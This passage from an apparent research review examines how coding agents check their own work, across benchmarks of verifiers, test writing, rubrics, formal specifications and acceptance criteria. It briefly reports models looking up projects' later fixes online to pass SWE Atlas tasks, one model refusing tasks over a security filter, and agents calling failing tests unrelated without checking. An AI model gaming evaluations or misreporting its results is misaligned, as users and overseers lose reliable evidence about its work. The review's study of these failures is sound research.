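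The limit cannot explain the results for function calls, because these need no executions. In Pi, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more valid cases than the low-effort ones, but also 128 more invalid ones. They corrected only three earlier false acceptances.

### Errors in the benchmarks' own verifiers

VerifierBench evaluates agents' verifiers by comparing their verdicts with correct ones. Yin and colleagues checked the verifiers that came with the source benchmarks by running each one on the cases they had built for its task. They settled any disagreement by going back to the task's requirements, and repeated the runs to see whether the verdicts stayed the same. They also altered the conditions in a verifier one at a time, and required each change to produce a different verdict on at least one case.

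The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks:

- In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.
- One Terminal-Bench task was supposed to confirm that a web page triggered no alert, but it also passed pages when the browser failed to start.
- Another Terminal-Bench task gave contradictory verdicts on the same work.
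- In five tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, the answer key contradicted the rules on leaving out optional arguments.
- In three SWE-bench tasks, the verifier misread the symbol `<-` in the test output as a result, and gave full credit when the test report was empty.

Terminal-Bench lost all 37 of its tasks, nearly all of them to a single bug. The other benchmarks lost 8 of 230, or about 3.5%. The overall figure of 17% therefore overstates how often such verifiers are wrong, but it also shows how much damage one error in shared code can do. (Luo and colleagues used TerminalBench 2.1 to grade their runs, and it is unclear whether the same bug affects that version.)

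Several of these verifiers passed work they had not tested. They would have falsely reassured an agent that trusted them, just as a bad test written by the agent would. Users have rarely audited the tests they supply this carefully, so an agent given a user's tests may still need to question a surprising result. The 222 remaining verifiers could also contain errors, since a verifier and the researchers' label can agree and both be wrong.

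### Writing tests for code that already works

Developers also ask agents to write tests for existing code, so that later changes do not break it unnoticed. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill with 90 Test Writing tasks. In each task, the agent receives a project that lacks tests for some important behaviour, along with a short description of what to test.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page gives an example task that asks for five tests of the export feature in paperless-ng, a program for archiving documents. One test has to show that documents are intact after being exported, wiped from the database and imported again. Another has to show that a second export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed.

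The agent's tests must pass three checks:

1. The agent submits a list of the tests it added, and a language model confirms that the list is accurate.
2. The graders run the tests on the working code, where all of them must pass. They then disable the code under test and run them again, and this time all of them must fail.
3. A language model judges the tests against a rubric written by software engineers. The tests must meet every item about the behaviour they have to cover. Other items, such as whether the tests are in the right folder, do not affect the score.

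The second check is a crude form of mutation analysis, because it disables the relevant code instead of planting a small fault. In the shop example, the agent's test with five orders would satisfy this check, because it passes when the export works and fails when the export is removed. But the test cannot detect a slow export. The rubric is a better measure of rigour. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model passed the second check more often than it met the required rubric items, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, and that even the best models missed edge cases.

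Writing more tests did not improve the results. Models that wrote many tests failed the second check more often, because some of their tests were unrelated to the requested behaviour and kept passing after the graders disabled the code.

These are the highest scores on the current leaderboard, averaged over three attempts per task:

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% ± 5.3 |
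| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% ± 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% ± 5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% ± 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 49.6% ± 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 45.9% ± 6.0 |

The best agent still fails a third of the tasks, but some of the scores need careful interpretation. In July 2026 Scale Labs changed the tasks after noticing that models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the projects' later fixes online and in installed packages. Fable 5 also refused some tasks because they triggered a security filter, and each refusal counts as a failure.

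SWE Atlas can't show whether a test is too strict, because it runs the tests on only one correct version of the code. A high score therefore does not mean that a model has overcome the weakness VerifierBench found.

### Rubrics for work that no program can test

A model can also write the rubric for work that no program can test. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared rubrics written by models with those written by people.

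The benchmark has 1,147 requests, each with two responses, one of which people preferred. A judge model has to pick the preferred response, so guessing would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response looks better because it is much longer, more neatly formatted or more confidently worded.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no questions. The annotators saw only the request, so they could not tailor the questions to the responses. Each judge model then picked the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

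| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by about 26 points on average compared with the models' own. For most of the models, writing a rubric was only slightly better than having none. (Two models did worse than chance without a rubric, which is possible because many of the pairs were chosen to mislead.)

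Using more computation to produce the models' rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, and asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items from each human rubric.

The models' rubrics left out much of what people considered essential. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the items in the human rubrics. Between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human version. Some of these unmatched items did harm, though an unmatched item is not necessarily wrong. Formal specifications may omit even more. In *VeriBench*, a benchmark of formally verified programs, agents' theorems covered at most 11% of the reference theorems.

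In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out that the rate was missing and request it. The model's rubric only covered the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a 3% rate. Another user asked for Java code to convert any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the response to state that this was unrealistic and list the queries the code supported. The model's rubric instead required specific software libraries that the user had not mentioned, much like the unjustified conditions in VerifierBench.

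However, the annotators who wrote the human rubrics had to infer what the user wanted from the request, as the models did. The 26-point gap therefore measures how much better the annotators were at inferring it. A user who states the criteria directly might do better than the annotators, or might forget something a careful annotator would have included.

Even with the human rubrics, no judge got more than 85.3% of the pairs right. Some errors occurred because the judge ignored the rubric. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

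### Learning criteria from people's preferences

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap. They argue that model-written rubrics describe good responses in general, for instance as clear and complete. Both responses in a difficult pair may fit that description, so the rubric needs to identify how they differ.

Their method starts with about 36,600 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people marked the response they preferred. A language model sees both responses in a pair and proposes criteria that the preferred one meets better. This produces a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria. The method then learns how relevant each criterion is to a given request and how much weight it deserves. To compare responses a and b to a request x, it computes

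F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b).

Here αᵢ(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the request, and wᵢ is its general weight. The judge's verdict on that criterion is zᵢ, which is positive if a meets the criterion better and negative if b does. The method picks a if the total is positive.

Training adjusts α and w so that the total favours the responses people preferred. After each of the first two rounds, the method finds the pairs it still gets wrong or only just gets right, and generates new criteria from them. It also has a language model write plausible but inferior responses to make the comparisons harder. The method's name comes from support vector machines, an older classification method in which the cases closest to the boundary determine its position. For each new request, the method selects six criteria from the bank before seeing any response.

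In this experiment on RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B was right 59.0% of the time with its own rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The learned criteria thus narrowed the gap with the human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. Four other judge models scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same learned criteria, without retraining. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%.

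The learned criteria match the human rubrics in accuracy, but on 26.8% of the pairs one was right and the other wrong. The learned criteria did worse on safety, with 83.8% against 92.5%. The bank also has no criterion for whether the response did what the user asked, which is a serious omission for an agent that has to decide whether its work is finished. When one user wanted a personal statement polished, the learned criteria ranked a list of suggestions above the revised statement because the list was better organised.

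The result also does not show that models can devise good criteria unaided, because the method learned from tens of thousands of human choices. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the benchmark, but the remaining examples may still resemble it more than a new user's requests would. On three broader benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2%, while the same judge without a rubric averaged 87.0%.

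*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) works without human preferences. A model writes several rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates a set of sample responses. It then adds requirements that the rubric lacks and removes criteria that are shallow or irrelevant. Across five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the scores from the best competing method. The 9% is relative to another automatic method, so the gap from the experts' rubrics could still be large.

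## An experiment comparing self-written with supplied specifications

Agents' own checks often miss part of what the user wanted, but that does not show that agents would do better work if somebody else wrote the criteria. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the agent wrote its own specification of the required behaviour and checked its work against it. In another, it received a specification that the researchers had already built and audited. The harness, 250-step limit and hidden tests were the same throughout.

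Most of the specifications were formal, so a computer could check a program against them on every possible input, not just a few test cases.

### A specification that a computer can check

One task concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user reported that the axis was too short to fit a whole histogram drawn in the "step" style. Matplotlib was computing the axis limits from a simplified outline with some points missing, so it cut off part of the chart.

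A formal specification states the required behaviour in a language with exact rules. Here it describes a function that takes a list of points and returns the four edges of a box. If the list is not empty, the box must be:

- large enough: every point (x, y) satisfies left ≤ x ≤ right and bottom ≤ y ≤ top;
- tight: at least one point lies exactly on each edge.

The faulty code breaks the size rule because some points fall outside its box. Without the tightness rule, a box a thousand times too large would be acceptable.

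The next step is to write the function in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that its result obeys both rules for any list of points. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic or from a stated assumption. One assumption here is that an existing matplotlib routine returns every point when simplification is turned off. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* (2026) describes real bugs from SWE-bench projects where a formal specification can distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code, but the projects' tests cannot.

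The proof is about the Lean version of the function, but matplotlib runs Python, so the agent also has to write an ordinary Python patch. In the experiment's stricter conditions, three language-model judges decide by majority vote whether the two versions behave alike.

Ma and colleagues wrote each specification for three formal systems and also in structured English, which no program can check. Nagini checks Python code annotated with conditions, and Velvet checks programs in a small language embedded in Lean. Both search for the proof automatically. In the third system, Lean itself, the agent writes the proof.

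### Building the supplied specifications

An agent wrote each specification with access to the issue, the developers' correct patch and the hidden tests. It asked whether a program could satisfy the specification and still fail a hidden test, and adjusted the specification accordingly. The formal versions then had to pass several checks:

- The corrected function had to satisfy the specification, and the original faulty one had to fail it.
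- When the researchers planted small faults in the corrected function, the specification had to reject at least 80% of them. Across these tasks and a second set, it rejected 99%.
- The formal version of the function and the repaired Python code had to agree on generated inputs, usually at least 100,000 of them.
- Language models that had not seen the correct patch tried to write wrong programs that satisfied the specification. They also tried to work out the fix from it.

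One task was to make Django clear an object's identifier from memory after deleting the object. Although the fix is a single line, the auditors found two wrong programs that satisfied an early version of the specification. Both would have needed an extra database query. After the researchers rewrote the specification, the auditors tried 20 more programs. Only one satisfied it, and it was a correct alternative that passed the hidden tests.

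In the experiment, the agent saw the required behaviour and the assumptions about existing code, but not the working function or its proof.

### What a correct specification added

| Condition | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% |
| Agent writes its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| Agent learns which functions and files to edit | 88.2% |
| Agent receives the correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

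The ranges cover the three formal systems. Writing a specification did not help the agent, although it could check its work against the specification any number of times. In four runs with Nagini, the agent solved an average of 84.8% of the tasks, compared with 85.05% when it had only the issue, and read more than twice as much text.

The correct specification helped a great deal, but it also told the agent which functions to edit. The 88.2% figure suggests that this information accounts for only a small part of the gain. That run seems to have been unusually poor, however, because four other runs of the same condition all scored between 91.4% and 93.0%. The averages over four runs with Nagini give a different division:

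issue only 85.05% → location 92.30% → location and specification 96.45%.

Of the total gain of 11.4 points, 7.25 came from knowing where to edit and 4.15 from the specification.

The same problem affects the comparison that Ma and colleagues consider the most telling. It uses stricter scoring, in which the patch must pass the hidden tests, the formal version must satisfy the specification, and the judges must agree that the two match. They write that the two conditions differ only in who wrote the specification, but the agent with the supplied one also knew where to edit. Another condition makes it possible to separate the two effects:

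| Condition, with stricter scoring | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own specification | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Own specification, location given | 92.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| Supplied specification, which includes the location | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

In the study's fairest comparison, where the agent knew the location in both cases, supplied specifications added 3.0, 2.2 and 4.0 points over self-written ones. These gains are much smaller than the headline figure of about 10 points, but they still eliminated between a quarter and two-fifths of the remaining failures.

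The specification helped more on some tasks than on others. In the four Nagini runs, adding it to the location raised success by a further 10.7 points on tasks where the fix had to make three to five failing tests pass. On fixes that touched several files, where the agent's main difficulty was finding all the places to change, the two together raised success by 19.8 points, but the specification added nothing beyond the location.

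### Requirements that the request never stated

The researchers built the supplied specifications from the correct patch and the hidden tests, so a specification can contain requirements that the request does not. In one issue, a routine in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, returned a threshold above 1 for scores that were probabilities, and the user suggested limiting thresholds to 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require that value. An agent that followed the user's suggestion would fail, but the supplied specification tells the agent to use infinity.

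Ma and colleagues found such disclosures in 17 of the 500 Nagini specifications, 37 of the Velvet ones and 11 of the Lean ones. They therefore describe the results with a supplied specification as an upper bound. If all 17 Nagini tasks failed without the specification and succeeded with it, they would account for 3.4 of the 4.15 points it added. The true share is probably smaller, since the agent could have solved some of these tasks anyway.

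The experiment also used only one model, on tasks it may have seen in training. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model that remembers a fix needs a specification less, so contamination may make the supplied specifications look less useful than they are. A stronger model also has less room to improve on these tests. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% without supplied specifications.

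### What the agents' own specifications left out

To find out why the self-written specifications did not help, Ma and colleagues ran a condition in which the agent wrote only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. Three language models then audited the specification. They could test programs against it and compare its assumptions with the real code. A specification passed if a majority accepted it on all five points in the table.

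| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on all five points | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Leaves part of the required behaviour unconstrained | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Rules out correct behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Accepts faulty versions of a function it describes | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excludes inputs that the corrected code should handle | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
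| Makes an improper assumption about existing code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Incomplete coverage was by far the most common fault. The specifications usually described individual functions correctly but left out other behaviour that the task required. In VerifierBench, by contrast, the agents' verifiers mostly failed by rejecting valid work. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent in this experiment had to supply a program that satisfied its specification, so it would have noticed a specification that rejected everything.

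Requiring the agent's program to satisfy the agent's own specification does not expose gaps in that specification. In each of four Nagini runs, the program satisfied the specification in at least 499 of the 500 tasks, yet about half of those specifications failed the audit. The results also varied between runs. Opus wrote an acceptable specification in all four runs for 118 tasks, in none for 139, and in only some for the other 243.

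In one example, a web address with a 16-digit year crashed a server running a Django form for choosing a date. The existing code handled ordinary invalid dates by returning a string built from the user's input, and the agent extended this to enormous years. The agent's specification had two outcomes, one for valid dates and one for everything else, and Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt. The agent then repeated the request that had caused the crash, got back "1234567821345678-1-1", concluded that the crash was gone and submitted the patch.

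The hidden test failed because it requires "0-0-0" for such a year. The agent's specification does not cover the returned text, so both the correct patch and the wrong one satisfy it. In a separate run, Opus wrote another specification for this task with the same gap, and all three auditors rejected it.

That verdict is harsher than it looks, because the auditors could see the developers' fix. The issue, as the paper quotes it, describes the crash but not what the form should return instead. The agents may therefore have been unable to infer some of the missing behaviour from the request. The 37% to 52% in the table includes such cases as well as requirements the agent overlooked.

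The auditors were fairly consistent, and all three agreed on 82% of the specifications in the repeated Nagini runs. But they were all language models, so they could have made the same mistakes.

### Faulty specifications and failed patches

Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications that agents had written alongside a patch. The auditors did not see the patch or its test results. Averaged over the three systems, 92.3% of specifications from unresolved tasks failed the audit, compared with 50.5% of those from resolved tasks.

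In the Nagini runs, the patch failed the hidden tests in 22.3% of cases where the specification was faulty and 2.1% of cases where it was sound. A sound specification was therefore a very good sign that the patch would pass, but most patches with faulty specifications passed too.

A difficult task could cause both a bad specification and a bad patch. The researchers correctly reply that the audit cannot simply be detecting success, because it rejected over half the specifications from resolved tasks in those runs. But this does not rule out difficulty as a common cause.

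The order of the agent's work suggests another explanation. In about three-quarters of the Nagini runs, the agent edited the project's code before it had both a specification and a program that satisfied that specification. In those runs, the specification often described a fix the agent had already chosen, as in the date example. As with the FrodoKEM code, a proof cannot reveal a misreading that the code and the specification share.

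The proofs were therefore poor evidence that the patches worked. In one Nagini run, 498 of the 500 submissions came with a valid proof. Of those 498 patches, 429 (86.1%) passed the hidden tests, compared with 86.2% of all 500.

### Wrong patches that pass the hidden tests

The hidden tests miss errors too. Ma and colleagues took the patches Opus wrote from the issue alone and had a language model look for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. They counted a difference only if they could turn it into a test that Opus's patch failed and the developers' patch passed.

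This lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper describes the difference as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8 percentage points of all tasks. In numbers, 425 patches passed the hidden tests and 134 of them then failed the audit, which is about 32%. (One passage in the paper's appendix says that this audit was never run, although two tables report it, so the figure needs some caution.)

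*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a different way of finding such patches. The method generates tests for code affected by the fix, writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then adds more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041).

A patch that differs from the developers' version may still be acceptable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recounts that the SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular details of the developers' patch. They revised or removed these tests before counting the rejected patches. The audit in SWE-PROOF could also reject acceptable patches, because a test of an arbitrary detail can pass on the developers' patch and fail on the agent's. Some of the 134 rejected patches may therefore be valid. Still, both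 studies suggest that a substantial minority of patches that pass these hidden tests are wrong.

### Requirements in structured English

Few users write formal specifications, so the English version is closer to what an agent might receive in practice. Most of its acceptance criteria take the form "when this happens, the system shall do that".

| Condition | Hidden tests | Hidden tests and audit |
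|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Agent writes the requirements | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| Agent writes the requirements, location given | not reported | 64.6% |
| Agent receives the requirements | 97.8% | 80.0% |

With the supplied requirements, Opus passed the hidden tests more often than with any formal specification. The audit then lowered that score by 17.8 points, while the stricter scoring lowered the average for the formal specifications by only 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap left by the tests, and that the English version does not narrow it at all.

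Their figures do not support this conclusion. The audit searched for any relevant difference from the developers' patch. The stricter scoring for the formal versions checked whether a program satisfied the specification and matched the patch. A patch could meet that standard and still differ from the developers' version in behaviour the specification leaves out. The researchers did not run the audit on any patch with a proof, so nobody knows how many it would have rejected.

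The English requirements look better when audited results are compared with each other. They raised the score from 58.2% to 80.0%. The agent that wrote its own requirements and knew where to edit reached 64.6%, so the supplied requirements added 15.4 points beyond the benefit of knowing the location. The formal specifications showed a much smaller gain, partly because the hidden tests left them so little room for improvement.

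The supplied requirements were also much more thorough than most requests. They averaged 14.7 acceptance criteria per task, compared with 8.2 in the agent's own. The one-line Django fix for deleted objects had thirteen criteria, including one that forbade any additional database query. A user who wrote two or three criteria might see a smaller benefit. In RubricBench, too, models' own criteria were less useful than those written by people who had thought carefully about the request.

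### Larger tasks

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the developers' patches are about ten times as long.

| Condition | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Issue only | 61.2% |
| Agent writes its own formal specification | 49.2–50.8% |
| Agent learns which functions and files to edit | 61.2% |
| Agent receives the correct formal specification | 55.8–59.9% |
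| Agent receives the requirements in English | 73.1% |

In this experiment, asking the agent to write a formal specification lowered its score by more than 10 points, and supplying one did not help. Supplying requirements in English raised success by 11.9 points, from 61.2% with the issue alone to 73.1%. All the scores fell after the audit, but the agent still did 14 points better with the English requirements (31.4%) than with the issue alone (17.4%).

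The formal specifications may have failed to help because they cover too little of each change. The patches are far longer than those for the smaller tasks, but the formal specifications describe no more functions, so they cover only the core of the change. The researchers suggest that these specifications drew the agent's attention to that core and away from the rest. The English versions are broader and often state which existing behaviour must stay the same. OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which makes the exact scores uncertain, but every condition used the same tasks.

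## Benchmarks that state acceptance criteria in the request

Supplying requirements in English improved the agent's patches in that experiment, but users also need to know whether to believe an agent's report that it met the requirements. The report is reliable only if the agent reads each criterion, runs a check that tests it, and compares the outcome with the correct result. The agent in the invented shop never tested the rule about unknown columns and tested the rule about leading zeros incorrectly.

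### From reading a criterion to following it

Some criteria are in a project's files instead of the request, and agents rarely look for them there. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules for AI-written contributions. In 347 runs, the harness had not already loaded the file containing the relevant rule, and the agents opened that file in 12 of them.

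Some of these rules require contributors to run certain checks before submitting. Without any prompting, GPT-5.5 ran at least one required check in 92% of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42% and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%. The researchers then quoted the rule in a file that the harness loads at the start, so that the agent no longer had to find it. The rates changed little, to 92%, 46%, 42% and 8% respectively. Agents that run checks seem to do so by default, and reading the rule seems to have little effect.

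The agents were able to run the checks. When a message named the rule they had broken and asked them to fix the submission, they ran a required check in 58 of 62 cases. Yang and colleagues also credit reminders and quotations with restoring verification, but their figures show a clear effect only for this message. The standard was also low, because a check counted even if it failed. Agents that run checks may run fewer than the user asked for. *AgentLens* reports that agents failed to follow verification instructions in at least 10 of 32 reviews, in some cases by running narrower checks than requested.

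Many software projects have a context file, such as AGENTS.md, that tells agents how to work on the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents follow these instructions in ordinary development. Voria and colleagues matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 projects. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script for each instruction to check whether a commit complied with it.

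For 2,053 instructions, the researchers had both an accepted script and at least one relevant commit. The average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents complied less with instructions about testing (49.2%) than with instructions about how to write the code (63.6%), and this difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Agents usually followed an instruction either in every relevant commit (54.4% of instructions) or in none (37.3%).

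These rates cover only instructions with results visible in a commit, such as adding a test file or using a particular framework. They do not show how often agents ran tests when told to, because running a test leaves no trace in a commit. The measurement is also rough, since only 71.3% of the 94 scripts that one of the researchers reviewed tested what the instruction required. The median commit changed a single file, so an agent that put its new tests in a separate commit might appear to have broken a rule. Some of the compliance may also be coincidental, because nobody observed the same agents without the context files.

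*SWE-Gate* provides a better comparison because it ran the same tasks with and without the criterion. In one task, the issue requires an explicit error when a program encounters an unsupported data type. The added criterion, taken from a real code review, is that the error message must name the type. One hidden test checks for the error, and another checks that the message includes the type's name.

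The 221 patches that broke a constraint all came from runs in which the agent had been given the constraint in writing. The researchers then repeated all 303 tasks without it:

| Model | Functional passes, constraint shown | Of these, constraint met | Functional passes, constraint omitted | Of these, constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 229 | 125 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 217 | 110 |
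| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 212 | 115 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 48 | 10 |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 706 | 360 |

About half of the working patches met a constraint the agent had never seen. Stating the constraint raised this share to about two-thirds, and the number of patches that passed both the functional and the constraint tests rose from 360 to 423. GPT-5.5 accounts for more than half of that increase. Fewer patches passed the functional tests, though, perhaps because the agents had more to get right. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

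Stating a criterion therefore helps, but about a third of the working patches still broke a constraint the agent had been given. In those cases, the agent may have tested the constraint incorrectly or not at all. *SWE-Gate* doesn't distinguish the two, because it evaluates the patches and not the agents' tests.

### How often agents test every criterion

*FeatureArc* examines the agents' tests. Each of its 73 tasks follows one software feature through two to ten stages, for a total of 263 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a run and returns its identifier. It then adds a function that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and later extends the feature to accept files.

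For each stage, the agent receives a requirements document with acceptance criteria, and an interface contract that specifies details such as function names and error messages. The agent works in one session for all stages and builds on its earlier code. Hidden tests evaluate every stage, but the agent never receives the results.

The criteria match the hidden tests more closely than most users' requests would. A language model wrote them with access to the developers' code and the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The researchers also removed five tasks because their tests required something the specifications did not mention.

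Before seeing the hidden tests, three language models classified each stage from its log by whether the agent's checks exercised all the acceptance criteria, some of them, only implementation details, or no behaviour at all. Each stage received the majority label, and the first author settled cases in which all three disagreed. The first author also labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 161 (89.4%).

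The label is based only on what the checks exercise. In the shop example, adding one request for an unknown column would be enough for the label "all", even though the tests of speed and leading zeros would still be inadequate.

| Model | Checks exercised all criteria | Passed hidden tests | Passed hidden tests when the agent's last test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.4% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
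| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 70.3% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 62.7% | 50.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 78.3% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.2% | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 70.0% | 43.0% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.4% | 40.3% | 41.5% |
| All stages | 68.4% | 50.4% | 52.7% |

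(The hidden tests here are those for the stage's new behaviour.)

Agents given the criteria usually test all of them, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in fewer than a third of its stages. The code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where the agent tested every criterion, compared with 42.1% of stages where it tested only some.

Difficult stages might explain this gap, since agents may both test less and fail more often on them. To rule this out, the researchers compared agents within each of the 190 stages where some agents had tested all the criteria and others only some. They calculated each group's pass rate in each stage, then averaged across stages. The gap barely changed, with an average pass rate of 50.4% for agents that tested all the criteria and 38.5% for the others.

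This comparison still does not show that thorough testing produced the better code. The two groups contain different agents, and the two models that tested all the criteria least often also passed the fewest stages. The agents in a group also build on their own earlier code, so some start with better code than others. The 12-point difference is best read as an upper estimate of what an agent would gain by testing the remaining criteria.

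### What a passing self-test adds

An agent that tests every criterion still fails the hidden tests in 45% of stages. The result of the agent's own tests is an even weaker predictor of whether the code passes the hidden tests. The last test the agent ran passed in 73.8% of all stages, and the code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those, compared with the 50.4% expected without knowing the agent's result. When the last test failed, the code passed the hidden tests in 45.2% of cases. A comparison within stages gives similar rates of 52.9% after a passing test and 47.9% after a failing one.

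GPT-6 Astra's runs were slightly less likely to succeed when the last test passed than they were overall. In this setting, a user learns very little from reading "all tests pass" at the end of a run.

Luo and colleagues found agents' checks more informative than *FeatureArc* did, but they examined the first round of checks, when many errors are still easy to find. In *FeatureArc*, the last test comes after the agent has repaired whatever its earlier tests exposed, so the remaining errors are mostly ones its tests cannot detect. Passing the last test would therefore be less informative even if the agents tested equally well in both studies.

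A failing test should at least prompt the agent to recheck its work. But in 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it, and it rarely ran the test on the starting code to confirm this. Some of these explanations were probably right, given how often the code then passed the hidden tests.

### Errors carried over from earlier stages

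Even when the agent tested every criterion listed for a stage, many of the remaining errors were in older code. Among stages that failed despite this testing, 62% followed an earlier failed stage that the agent had not noticed. The earlier criteria still applied, but the agent's code had stopped meeting them or had never met them.

Suppose the function that starts a run returns the wrong identifier. The function that waits for the run calls this first function, so it may wait for the wrong thing. A test of the waiting function can miss the error if the test replaces the first function with a stand-in or assumes the identifier is correct. To catch the error, the agent would have to retest the first stage's criteria, but the request for the second stage includes no reminder to do so.

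In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. Agents repaired the mistake in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice it, so detection is a bigger obstacle than repair. The agents also did not test more after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a successful one.

The outcome of the previous stage is a far better guide than the agent's own tests:

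| Previous stage | Passed hidden tests | Passed hidden tests when the agent's last test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows, a passing self-test adds only one or two points.

The researchers traced the causes of failed later stages, because a weak agent or a difficult feature could make both an earlier and a later stage fail without one causing the other. An earlier defect was wholly responsible for 47.1% of the later failures and partly responsible for another 25.9%. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of features worked as a whole.

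This problem matters more to users who keep extending the same program, because each new request relies on work that the agent has reported as finished. Users who make a single self-contained request will not face it in the same form.

### Tests that expect the wrong result

Inherited errors explain only some of the failures. In 239 stages that were either the first or followed a successful stage, the agent tested every criterion and its last test passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. In 54.4% of these stages, the code had faulty logic or followed a misreading of the specification. In another 24.3%, it missed a case or implemented only part of the requirement.

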